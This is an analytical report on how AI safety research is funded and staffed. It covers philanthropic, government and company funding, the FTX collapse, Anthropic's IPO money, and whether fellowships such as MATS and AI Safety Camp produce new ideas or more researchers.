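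Governments mostly fund their own institutes and research programmes. The British government has announced about $159 million for its AI Security Institute and related grants, and its research agency ARIA has a $74 million programme. Canada, Australia, the United States and the EU have smaller ones.

Investors have put at least $268 million into five start-ups that people count as AI safety companies. About four fifths of that went to Protect AI, HiddenLayer, Gray Swan and Lakera, which mainly sell security for AI systems. Only the $50 million that went to the fifth, Goodfire, clearly paid for interpretability.

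The AI companies don't publish what they spend on alignment, so outsiders can only estimate it. Their joint AI Safety Fund has received just over $10 million from developers and philanthropists since late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The companies must spend much more than that on salaries, since Berger writes that safety staff at the big companies can earn millions of dollars a year. At $1 million each, the 85 full-time researchers in McAleese's count would cost $85 million a year, and the 373 people in Glass.ai's much broader count would cost $373 million. Neither figure includes computing power. The companies may spend about as much on alignment as Coefficient Giving does.

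### How far to trust the totals

The history compiled from 323 dated events is also the broadest attempt to add up the field's funding. Its compiler recorded each event's year, actor, topic, source and, where relevant, amount. To avoid double counting, the compiler kept itemised grants separate from funders' annual totals, venture investments, and pledges or budgets. The itemised grants total $764 million, including about $415 million from philanthropists, $339 million from governments and $9 million from the companies' joint fund.

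That $764 million comes from only 79 entries. Some cover a funder's whole year, but the bulletin counts 226 public AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025 alone, so the list must leave out a lot. The compiler also searched recent years much more thoroughly than early ones, which exaggerates growth.

Many of the government entries are funding announcements. Canada's C$50 million covers five years and Australia's A$29.9 million covers four, but both appear in full next to grants that recipients have already spent.

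The breakdown by topic is the weakest part. Field-building is the largest topic, at $326 million, partly because the compiler counted the British taskforce as field-building, although the taskforce became an institute that mostly tests models. Another $84 million has no specific topic.

The dataset records only $1.04 million for interpretability, which is implausibly low. Large companies funded much of the work themselves, and grants to organisations that study several subjects tend to be listed under other headings. The compiler concludes that there are about 37 times as many interpretability papers as you would expect from the funding. But the calculation leaves out venture capital. Adding Goodfire's $50 million would multiply the funding by 49 and erase the gap, so the finding depends on which kinds of money you count.

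### Did governments overtake philanthropy?

The compiler's report that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 is partly right. So is the claim, made by critics of Coefficient Giving's dominance, that it gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder.

In 2023, the British government announced £100 million (about $125 million) for its AI taskforce, more than the two biggest philanthropic funders gave combined. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) spent about $46 million on AI safety that year, and SFF gave $42 million.

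The claim is weaker after that. The dataset has no annual total for Coefficient Giving after 2024, because the compiler could not find one. Coefficient Giving later reported committing $519 million over 2024 and 2025, more than all the government money in the dataset. Its commitments can also cover several years, so this isn't a comparison of money spent. The dataset also misses some government money, including the Canadian and German commitments to LawZero. Governments have become a major source of funds, but they probably haven't stayed ahead.

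The "ten times" claim compares individual funders, and for 2025 it is nearly true of philanthropic ones. Coefficient Giving gave about 11 times as much as SFF but only 7 times as much as Longview. The claim is less true of governments, since the British institute's budget of about £50 million a year is more than a sixth of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. If the bulletin's 2026 forecasts are right, Coefficient Giving will give only three times as much as Longview and four times as much as the OpenAI Foundation that year.

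Coefficient Giving's share of the philanthropic total is also falling. The bulletin's figures add up to a share of about 74% in 2025 and 56% in 2026, though they count some money twice because funders give to each other. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Benjamin Todd put Good Ventures' share at over 50% in early 2025.

A non-profit looking for a grant may still have few funders to choose from, because government institutes spend much of their money on their own staff. In January 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in commitments from "a diverse group" of funders, and named five in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). A grant record reproduced on Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* page lists $28.7 million over three years from Open Philanthropy. If the announced total includes the whole grant, Open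 Philanthropy, one of the five funders, supplied up to 95% of the money.

### Does money lead research or follow it?

If funders steer research, funding for a topic should come before the important work on it. The evidence is mixed, and depends partly on whether a grant funds a topic or people.

Funding for evaluations seems to have followed the research. The non-profit ARC Evals (now METR) began testing models for dangerous capabilities in 2022, and Apollo Research followed in 2023. The dataset has no itemised grants for evaluations before 2024 and about $97 million after that, nearly all from 2024 and 2025. However, $76 million of that is for government bodies in Canada, Australia, the United States and the EU, which also do other work.

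The dataset also records only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy for evaluations, which can't be right. In October 2024, the *Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding* found that 68% of the funder's technical safety grant money so far that year (about $19 million of $28 million) had gone to evaluations and benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do.

The often-repeated 68% figure came from a few hours' work. The analyst downloaded Open Philanthropy's public list of grants, removed the policy grants, and sorted the rest by topic, usually by the grant's name alone. The post says that there are "definitely errors". The list was also incomplete, since Berger later gave a total of $46 million for the year. If none of the missing $18 million went to evaluations, their share was about 41%, and if all of it did, about 80%. Evaluations were therefore a large part of the portfolio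 but may not have been the majority.

In the same analysis, grants for everything else fell from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million in 2024. Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks, so the funder may not have been abandoning most alignment research in favour of measurement. In 2025 Open Philanthropy issued another call, covering a range of research directions, and its technical safety giving more than tripled.

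Berger's explanation for the increase suggests that the funder was paying for more people to pursue ideas researchers had already found. In early 2025 the team saw that more capable models had made safety experiments more tractable. Progress was now limited mainly by money and people, rather than by the difficulty of finding a useful line of research.

But the call for benchmarks probably did steer some researchers. One grant gave Princeton $1,045,620 to develop a benchmark for AI agents that write software. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, defun (2024) objected that at least two of the grants went to professors who were themselves developing agents, and so advancing AI capabilities. A call for proposals can bring academics into a subject quickly, but some of them would have done similar work anyway, and a good benchmark also helps people build more capable systems.

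Redwood Research is a better example of funding coming before the idea. Open Philanthropy gave it $9.4 million in 2021, the year it was founded, and $10.7 million in 2022. The FTX Future Fund added $6.6 million. These grants came to almost $27 million, all before Redwood published *AI Control* at the end of 2023. The funders were paying for a group that later came up with AI control, and could not have been following its success because it wasn't yet a research agenda. In 2026, with the idea established, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

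Redwood is easy to remember because the bet on it worked, but nobody seems to have compared it with all the other young organisations that received general support. The timing of a grant can also mislead. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety jumped to $43 million in 2017, including $30 million for OpenAI, and the first major RLHF paper appeared the same year. The grant probably had little to do with the paper, because OpenAI received the money in March and the paper came out in June.

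Agent foundations shows how hard it is to separate a funder's judgement from everyone else's. Grants for the subject declined after 2021, and Todd lists most agent foundations work among the things Open Philanthropy did not fund. Todd guesses that many organisations in the excluded categories could get only about 25% of the available philanthropic money and had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to win a grant in a recent SFF round, limits that would be enough to shrink almost any subject.

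But MIRI's leaders had judged one of their programmes mostly a failure before the grants declined, and interest was shifting to large neural networks. Researchers would probably have left even if funding hadn't changed, though perhaps not as many. The dominant funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports some mathematical work. In 2026 it approved $10 million for an institute, led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

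### What happened when FTX collapsed

An unexpected loss of funding should give better evidence, because it is unrelated to the quality of the research. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and its philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund, stopped paying grants. The fund had pledged about $160 million. The 323-event dataset records only $18.7 million in payments to named AI safety recipients, and another estimate puts the total for AI safety at $32 million.

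The difference between $160 million and $18.7 million does not measure what alignment researchers lost. The larger figure probably includes money for the fund's other causes, such as preventing pandemics, and some grantees received money that doesn't appear in the smaller figure.

After the bankruptcy, FTX's creditors could also try to recover money that the fund had already paid. The effect on a grantee depended mostly on its other funders. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theoretical group, still had most of its grant and had other supporters who were happy to fill the gap. It set the money aside and returned it in 2024, minus legal and administrative costs, according to ARC's *Funding from FTX*. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, went through settlement proceedings and also gave everything back, according to its post *BERI returns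 all FTX funds*. Cointelegraph's *FTX probes $6.5M in payments to AI safety group amid clawback crusade* reports that the bankruptcy estate investigated $6.5 million in payments to the Center for AI Safety.

Smaller recipients seem to have faced less risk in the end. A court document discussed in *habryka's quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it uneconomical to sue many of the smaller groups that got FTX money through another charity. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, the deadline for new claims against grantees passed in November 2024. But the smaller recipients had gone two years without knowing whether they would have to repay money they might already have spent.

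The dataset's count of AI safety preprints rose from 427 in 2022 to 890 in 2023 and 2,191 in 2024 despite the lost grants, which suggests the grants may not have been essential to the field's output. SFF more than doubled its giving in 2023, which may have replaced some of the money.

The collapse of FTX is good evidence that relying on one donor is risky, but weak evidence about how much money affects research. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, and interest in AI safety then rose so quickly that it could have hidden a large loss. A useful comparison would follow the people and projects that lost an FTX grant alongside similar ones that never had one, but nobody seems to have done this. The people most affected were probably those who had left a job expecting a grant and then had to find another, and they are also the hardest to trace.

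### Should one funder be so dominant?

FTX provided a relatively small share of the field's funding. Losing Coefficient Giving would be much worse, which is one of the main arguments for creating other funders of a similar size.

Another argument that money steers research is that many groups depend on one funder. Todd says groups that Good Ventures supports often get 80% of their money from it. At many of these groups, one grantmaker's decision can determine whether the organisation survives, and no other funder could take over most of the budget. An adviser to large donors describes strategy meetings in which staff asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. If this happens often, people drop ideas before proposing them, so the funder influences research it never reviews, and lists of grants would not show that influence.

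Dependence on one funder matters partly because the funder can be wrong. Its grantmakers have limited time and tend to share assumptions, and they are less likely to correct each other's mistakes than people in separate organisations would be. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, which gets money out faster but leaves fewer people to notice a mistake.

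The case against adding funders starts with a shortage of grantmakers. In late 2025, only three people at Coefficient Giving investigated technical safety grants, and they handled over $140 million that year. One of its staff estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluated AI safety grants. A new funder might hire its grantmakers from an existing one, which would add administration but few new opinions. An inexperienced funder would probably also choose worse grants at first, and multiple funders have to spend time coordinating to avoid funding the same work.

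More funders also make it more likely that somebody will pay for a harmful project, such as one that mainly makes AI more capable. Suppose that each of $n$ funders independently has a probability $p$ of approving it. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each funder independently has a 5% chance of backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one does is 23% with five funders and 54% with fifteen. This increase in risk with the number of funders is known as the unilateralist's curse.

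The same formula applies to good ideas that most funders would reject. If each funder has a 20% chance of recognising such an idea, its chance of being funded rises from 20% with one funder to 67% with five and 96% with fifteen. So the argument depends on whether the field loses more from missing good projects or from funding harmful ones. For most alignment research, missing good projects seems like the bigger problem, because a failed experiment usually wastes only time and money. Funding harmful projects may be the bigger problem for research that could also speed up dangerous AI.

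Both calculations assume that funders make independent mistakes. If funders have the same training and friends, both the benefit and the harm would be smaller. Funders could also reduce the harm by discussing risky proposals with each other. This favours a few large funders with different views over one funder or a hundred.

Coefficient Giving agrees that the field needs more funders. Its essay *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* says that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal grants, partly because Good Ventures is poorly placed to support some areas. This is Coefficient Giving's own estimate, but a dominant funder has little obvious reason to exaggerate what it is missing. It is quite hard to find anyone in the field without a stake in this debate. The donor adviser who argues for more funders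 would gain business from them, and acknowledges the conflict of interest. Transformer, a publication that covers the debate, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

### The money from Anthropic

Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 may soon make the argument about Coefficient Giving look dated. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three separate pools of money, all in Anthropic shares.

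Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which was worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion to charity, and the company has promised to match their gifts with up to three shares for each one given. At $95 a share, the match would add about $53 billion. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their stakes, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but Anthropic's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

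Little of this money has been distributed so far. None of the commitments that Canelakes lists is for alignment research. Anthropic has committed $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers at non-profits to help them use AI, and $50 million to non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area. It has also given $40 million to a group that lobbies for AI safeguards.

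The employees' gifts seem more likely to reach alignment researchers. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch interviews with staff and institutions, which suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways to do good. Even 1% of the employees' pledges and the match would be about $760 million, roughly the total of all the itemised grants in the 323-event dataset.

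Thousands of current and former Anthropic employees could provide the variety of funders that critics of Coefficient Giving want, but they would all have ties to the same company. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, critics predict that these donors will favour research that doesn't threaten the AI industry and avoid groups that want to stop or slow it. The conflict of interest is especially direct for organisations that check AI companies' safety claims. Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Yet Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has noted that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing.

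The old and new money also overlap. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and in 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit (KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). A fall in Anthropic's share price could therefore reduce several sources of funding at once. The damage probably wouldn't resemble that from FTX's collapse, because Anthropic's employees earned their shares legitimately and nobody should be able to reclaim what they have already donated.

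Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Some of the money will then go into donor-advised funds, which let donors take the tax deduction immediately and choose the charities later, with no minimum annual payout. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its growth. If the new donors can't find people to judge research proposals, a lot of the money could stay in those funds for years.

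## Do fellowships produce new ideas, or more researchers for existing ones?

A research fellowship pays someone to work on a project for a few months under an experienced mentor. Some fellows develop their own ideas, while others help with a project the mentor already had in mind. Both are useful, but funders who hope for breakthroughs need to know which they are mostly paying for.

MATS is the largest fellowship in AI safety, and by one measure it leads more safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences than any other organisation. The Anthropic Fellows Program is newer, and its mentors all come from one company.

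### From application to first job

Advisers' views about which research is promising affect the MATS programme before any fellow applies. Filan and Kidd's *MATS mentor selection* describes a "chain of trust" in which advisers choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose the specific project. For the winter 2024–25 programme, 12 advisers rated 87 would-be mentors. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and took some with ratings between 5 and 7 to keep a variety of topics.

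About 2,200 people applied to MATS for about 120 places in summer 2026. A language model screened out the weakest applications and scored the rest. About 600 people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them, and MATS made offers to roughly 5% of the original applicants.

These details come from MATS (2026), an unsigned set of 31 analyses of fellow selection. Whoever produced it had MATS's internal application records and mentor ratings, but an AI coding agent seems to have done much of the work, since one problem is described as "Saved to project memory" and *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* explains a scoring rule "per memory". The summaries don't always match the numbers. According to one, applications explain at most about 25% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, but the figures for three cohorts are 8%, 34% and 26%. The tables are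 probably more reliable than the text around them, though they have problems too.

For people who want to do experiments, MATS combined the scores like this:

$$\text{score} = 0.50\,mR + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,S$$

Here $R$ is research skill, $T$ is technical skill (mostly engineering, with some mathematics) and $S$ is soft skills. The multiplier $m$ is 1 if the applicant's experience directly matches the research they applied to do, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.6 if it is distant. An applicant with distant experience who scores 9 out of 10 for research skill therefore gets the same credit as one with directly matching experience who scores 5.4.

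This seems like a reasonable way to find people who can be productive within twelve weeks. But it penalises outsiders, who may be the most likely to bring unfamiliar ideas. MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said in a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*) that people looking for new approaches should typically already be experts in another area.

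Once fellows arrive, the way projects are chosen varies a lot between mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists a cybersecurity group whose mentors set the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows. In an agent foundations group, the mentor and fellow agree on a topic by about the second week. The "megastream", a large group of mentors who share one application, begins with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows can also pitch their own ideas, and they get about a week to try projects out before stating their preferences. The researcher who pitched a project normally becomes its main mentor and makes the key decisions.

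MATS fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, write a research plan halfway through, and present their work after 10 to 12 weeks. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS accepts about 80% of those who do. According to Kidd, a fellow who wants a job afterwards needs a paper or some other visible result, and a reference from someone employers trust.

The Anthropic Fellows Program began as a pilot planned for 10 to 15 people. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and each fellowship now lasts four months. Mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose among them and help shape them. Anthropic says fellows primarily use open-source models and public interfaces, so they mostly get the company's expertise rather than its private models.

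MATS offers a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, or about $30,000 per fellow over a ten-week programme, excluding housing, meals, travel and staff. Actual computing costs are probably lower, because Kidd says most fellows spend nowhere near their full budget. *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026) puts Anthropic's stipend at $3,850 a week and its computing budget at $15,000 a month. Four months of both would cost about $127,000 per fellow.

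### MATS's headline numbers

In a 2026 call for applications, MATS said it had supported more than 500 researchers, who had co-authored over 200 papers with more than 12,300 citations. Among alumni who finished before 2025, 80% worked directly in AI safety or security and 10% had co-founded an active AI safety start-up.

The first number only shows that MATS is big. The paper count is about 0.4 per fellow, but it includes papers led by someone else and presumably leaves out work published only as a blog post. Citations average about 60 per paper, but a few famous papers could account for most of them. A heavily cited paper may also extend an existing idea, so neither figure is strong evidence of originality.

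The 80% figure is good evidence that alumni stay in the field, but much weaker evidence that MATS put them there, because the programme is so selective that many of those it accepts would probably have found another way in. Comparing alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place would show the programme's effect better than another survey. The figure also seems to include people doing independent research on a grant, whom Kidd counts as having permanent work in the field.

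The 80% figure also doesn't measure whether each person's work was helpful. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, someone who helped MIRI recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020 recalled that the participant they most clearly influenced became interested in AI, quit their job, and went to OpenAI to make its models more capable.

The 10% counts founders, not organisations, so three alumni who started one company together would count three times. Still, some of these organisations are significant. Kidd names three alumni who connected theory to new kinds of experiment: Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus; and Paul Riechers of Simplex. Other founders may have started organisations to pursue existing agendas.

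### What the alumni surveys add

An earlier MATS alumni survey had 72 respondents, a response rate of 46%. The 2025 survey had 123, about 28% of the 446 fellows Kidd counted in January 2026, though some of those fellows may not have been in the programme when the survey went out. People with good news are more likely to answer this kind of survey, and MATS warns in its analysis that respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni.

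MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* provides a check on how much this matters for publications. It uses a separate tracker of alumni papers, which doesn't depend on who answered a survey. The table below compares the tracker with the survey, combining people who did only the main programme with those who appear to have stayed for the extension. The table covers the 106 survey respondents whose cohorts had application data.

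| Cohort | Survey respondents | Published (survey) | Published (tracker) | At a safety organisation (survey) | At a frontier company (survey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (summer 2023) | 10 | 70% | – | 90% | 80% |
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 10 | 100% | 65% | 90% | 70% |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 23 | 74% | 76% | 100% | 78% |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 30 | 73% | 77% | 93% | 73% |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 33 | 36% | 59% | 97% | 94% |
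| 9 (winter 2026) | – | – | 14% | – | – |

The survey and the tracker show nearly the same publication rates for cohorts 6 and 7, so self-selection doesn't seem to have inflated those rates much. Cohort 5 has a much higher rate in the survey, but only ten of its members are in the sample. The rates for recent cohorts are low mostly because their members had had little time to publish.

The employment columns are not believable. They imply that 101 of the 106 respondents worked at safety organisations and 86 at frontier AI companies, and 86 is about as many full-time safety staff as McAleese counted at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined in 2025. The text under the table also gives a different range for safety organisations, 50% to 80% or more. The most likely explanation is that the analysis counted the same answers in both categories. Self-selection could also bias the job figures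 more than the paper figures, since people who have left the field have little reason to fill in a survey about it.

In MATS cohorts 5 to 8, 75% of the people who stayed for the extension had at least one paper in the tracker, compared with 59% of those who seem to have done only the main programme. Longer support may help people finish their work, but MATS also chooses who gets an extension, so some of the difference probably comes from picking stronger researchers.

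The survey also asked alumni how MATS had helped them. The most common answer in the analysis's table is better research or technical skill, with 32 mentions. A stronger CV has 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. The analysis's summary, that connections and validation dominated and alumni named skills less often, is defensible only if you add the last three answers together, which gives 75. None of the listed answers is about finding a new idea or research direction, so the survey doesn't measure how often that happened.

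### Is the field short of people who can lead research?

In a short memo, *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Kidd (2023) argued for something like MATS. Kidd wrote that powerful AI might arrive too soon for the existing teams to work through the problems one after another, and that nobody knew which approach would succeed. The field should therefore pursue many approaches at once, and choose ones unlikely to fail for the same reason. Kidd also argued that organisations should stay small, because growing beyond their capacity to manage research would dilute their vision.

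On this view, the field was mainly short of research leads, people who can decide what is worth studying and direct others. Engineers are easier to train or hire, and an extra engineer mostly speeds up an existing project, while an extra lead allows another project to start. Kidd's evidence included Redwood Research, which had shrunk partly because it could not find or train enough research managers, and MIRI, which had a long hiring freeze but hired five people as soon as one suitable lead joined. The memo proposed to produce more leads by giving promising people a good mentor and a group of peers.

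Some later evidence supports this. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that a lack of senior researchers to supervise junior ones was holding organisations back. Kidd said in the podcast that employers had money but struggled to hire, because they needed people who could soon manage others. One manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 direct reports. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that mentors thought 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but only 16% could found a new research organisation.

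However, organisations have grown much faster than the memo suggests. By Kidd's own account, Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and FAR.AI was doubling. Kidd also complained that few alignment organisations were being founded, but a record number were then founded in 2024. Either the shortage was less severe than Kidd thought, or programmes such as MATS helped to relieve it.

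MATS also has far more potential mentors than it can use. The 87 who applied for winter 2024–25 wanted to supervise about 223 fellows in total, but MATS had room for only 80. For winter 2026 it accepted only 27% of mentor applicants, as Kidd (2025) reports in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*. This suggests that people able to direct research are not extremely scarce, although many of the rejected applicants may not have been good enough, and supervising a fellow for an hour a week is easier than managing an employee. Even so, MATS could probably supervise more fellows if it had more money and places.

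Some of the confusion arises because "research lead" covers two different jobs. For *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), MATS interviewed 31 senior staff and sorted researchers into "connectors", who create new research agendas by linking theory to experiments, "iterators", who develop existing agendas, and "amplifiers", who manage people and projects. In the paper's table of needs by employer, no type of employer put connectors first. Small organisations and the safety teams at large companies most wanted iterators, and organisations of 10 to 30 people most wanted amplifiers.

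Kidd's explanation is that good connectors already have jobs, and often run organisations. That may be right, but employers also have an obvious reason to hire people for work already under way. The report describes a preference for a few promising directions, including those of MATS mentors, over "a profusion of speculative new agendas". So the shortage employers complain about seems to be mainly of people who can manage and extend known lines of work. The 2023 memo, by contrast, called for leads who would have their own view of the problem and pursue different approaches.

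Nearly all of this evidence comes from MATS, which benefits if funders believe the field needs more of the people it trains. The interviews probably reflect what employers think, but an outside organisation might have asked different questions.

### Where the ideas in fellowship papers came from

The 2023 memo anticipated the worry that fellows would adopt their mentors' views. Its slogan was "Download, but don't defer", and it cited fellows who had published useful criticisms of their mentors' theories. One of these theories was natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds tend to learn the same high-level concepts. These criticisms show that fellows can disagree with their mentors, although criticising an agenda is easier than starting one.

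Some of the best-known work from MATS and Anthropic's programme gives a more direct test:

- **Sparse autoencoders.** Cunningham and colleagues' 2023 paper came partly out of MATS, but the idea was older. Their co-author Lee Sharkey, who has mentored at MATS, had already tried it at Conjecture, and the newer researchers made it work in a more important setting.
- **Gradient routing.** This method controls which parts of a neural network learn from which data, so that people can later find or remove what it learned. Kidd credits it to Alex Turner, a long-standing mentor, and also mentions Alex Cloud, without making clear whether Cloud was a mentor or a fellow at the time.
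- **Open-source circuit tracing.** Anthropic's fellows released software that partly reveals the steps a model takes to reach an answer. Anthropic's programme page credits them with introducing the method, but the company's own interpretability team had published it in March 2025, before the fellows' release. The fellows' contribution was to let outsiders use it on open models.
- **Subliminal learning.** Fellows at Anthropic found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. A "teacher" model that loved owls produced lists of numbers, and a "student" trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. It only worked when both started from the same base model. This was a surprising finding, but Anthropic doesn't say whether a fellow or a mentor proposed the experiment.
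- **Self-other overlap.** This technique trains a model to represent itself and other people in similar ways, in the hope of making it less deceptive. Kidd names Marc Carauleanu, a MATS alumnus, as its originator. Carauleanu developed it at the company AE Studio, so MATS may have helped to train the person behind the idea without hosting the work.

Among the five famous examples, the ideas with a reasonably clear origin mostly came from a senior researcher or the host company. We can't estimate a rate from so few prominent cases, and credit for an idea is often hard to divide. Kidd said in the podcast that experienced researchers would probably remain the main source of new ideas. Fellowships can still help those researchers pursue more of their ideas. A mentor with five fellows can try several ideas in a summer, and if one succeeds, it becomes a new line of work partly because of the fellows.

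It would be more worrying if a shrinking share of fellows had ideas of their own. Kidd says the share of strong connectors among fellows seems to have fallen, though their number has probably risen as the programme has grown. One critic of the founders essay claimed that the typical fellow had got worse, and that half could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd rejected that claim and attributed the change to a shift from theoretical to experimental research. A participant in cohorts 4 and 8 thought quality had declined slightly, and remembered more very impressive and more very incompetent people in the earlier cohort.

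Kidd also said that mentors' ratings of fellows had consistently increased. MATS's own analysis shows no consistent increase in recent years, with the average rating staying between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from cohort 6 to cohort 9. These ratings are also weak evidence for the critic's view. Mentors may judge fellows mostly on how well they carry out a project, so a programme could lose people with original ideas without its ratings changing.

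As fellowships expand, their purposes may also change. In September 2026, USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) listed tracks in machine-learning performance and reinforcement learning alongside those in safety and security. More than 35% of past fellows have joined Anthropic to work on safety, which suggests that the programme is partly a way to recruit staff. Fellows who hope to be hired have a reason to choose projects that fit the company's existing interests.

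### A cheaper design: AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp organises teams around projects, each with its own research lead. One edition had 130 participants on 26 projects, an average of five per project, ranging from agent foundations to copyright litigation. This gave 26 people practice at leading research, while a typical MATS fellow works on a project under a more senior mentor. The camp may therefore be closer to what Kidd's memo recommended, though its leads probably get less expert guidance.

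Arb Research evaluated the camp and made a preliminary estimate that it produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 it received. The camp's organisers commissioned and paid for the evaluation. Arb gave the main role in it to someone with no connection to the camp, but another person at Arb had taken part in early editions.

MATS spends a similar amount, $30,000, on each fellow's stipend and computing, but its cost per additional researcher is higher if some fellows would have entered the field anyway. If half would have, the cost would be at least $60,000, and if four fifths would have, at least $150,000. These shares are hypothetical because nobody has measured the real one. A researcher from MATS may also be further along than one from the camp.

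The camp's organisers once said that a minimal edition would cost about $28,000, slightly less than MATS budgets for one fellow's stipend and computing over ten weeks. In the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a participant from the 2021–22 edition called it "incredibly cheap" and said it had influenced their decision to go further into AI safety, though less than MATS had. A funder who wants more people to try leading a project might do better to pay for several editions of the camp than for a few more fellows at MATS. Arb's estimate can't settle that, because it counts new researchers and not how many of them went on to lead anything.

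## Has growth made the field broader or narrower?

Fellowships have brought hundreds of people into alignment research, but more people don't necessarily bring more ideas. In other sciences, growth seems to make it harder for a new idea to get noticed.

### What happens to attention in large fields

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 90.6 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014. The database groups papers into 241 subjects, such as oncology or electrical engineering. Chu and Evans defined a field's size as the number of papers it produced in a year, and looked at how citations within the field changed with size.

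They gave two reasons for expecting large fields to favour famous papers. People with too much to read judge new work by how it relates to work they already know, so authors have to present their ideas as extensions of famous papers. New ideas also compete with each other, and if they arrive too quickly, none has time to build a following.

The table shows what their fitted models predict for fields of different sizes. The correlation in the first row would be 1 if the 50 most-cited papers stayed in the same order from one year to the next, and about 0 if the two orders were unrelated.

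| | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-to-year correlation of the top 50 papers | 0.25 | – | 0.74 |
| New papers with a positive disruption index | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| New papers above the cut-off for the most disruptive 5% | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% | 9 years | – | under 1 year |

When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of the field's citations. When it produced 100,000, they received 16.7%, and the less-cited half's share had fallen from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers got as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% got about 17% fewer each year.

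Some of these results are weaker than they look. The two rows on disruption use the index from Wu and colleagues, which is very sensitive to the length of reference lists. The correlation for small fields may be low partly because of chance. If only a few citations separate the 10th paper from the 40th, small random differences in citations will change the ranking.

Large fields also tend to be old, and an old field may have settled on famous papers for good reasons. Chu and Evans' *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* tries to separate size from age. After adjustment for calendar year, a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. A hundredfold increase would raise it by 0.18, but the difference in the table is 0.49. The two models aren't quite comparable, but size alone probably explains less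 than half of the raw difference.

The best evidence for the overload explanation is that individual authors change what they cite as their field grows. In electrical engineering, the same author's citations were about 2 percentage points more likely to go to a top 1% paper when the field was ten times larger.

A field can keep making progress while its list of most-cited papers stays the same. In molecular biology, a paper on a way to measure protein has been the most cited since 1982, and Chu and Evans concede that nobody would call the field stagnant.

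### Is alignment research large enough for this to matter?

By this standard, alignment research is still small. By July, the leading machine-learning conferences had accepted 999 safety papers for 2026, about ten times as many as in 2023. If the supplement's estimate applied, that growth would have raised the year-to-year correlation by only about 0.09, and the list of famous papers should still change a lot.

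But alignment researchers also have to follow machine learning in general, and artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans' data. If the size of AI as a whole is what matters, alignment researchers may already have the habits of people in a very large field.

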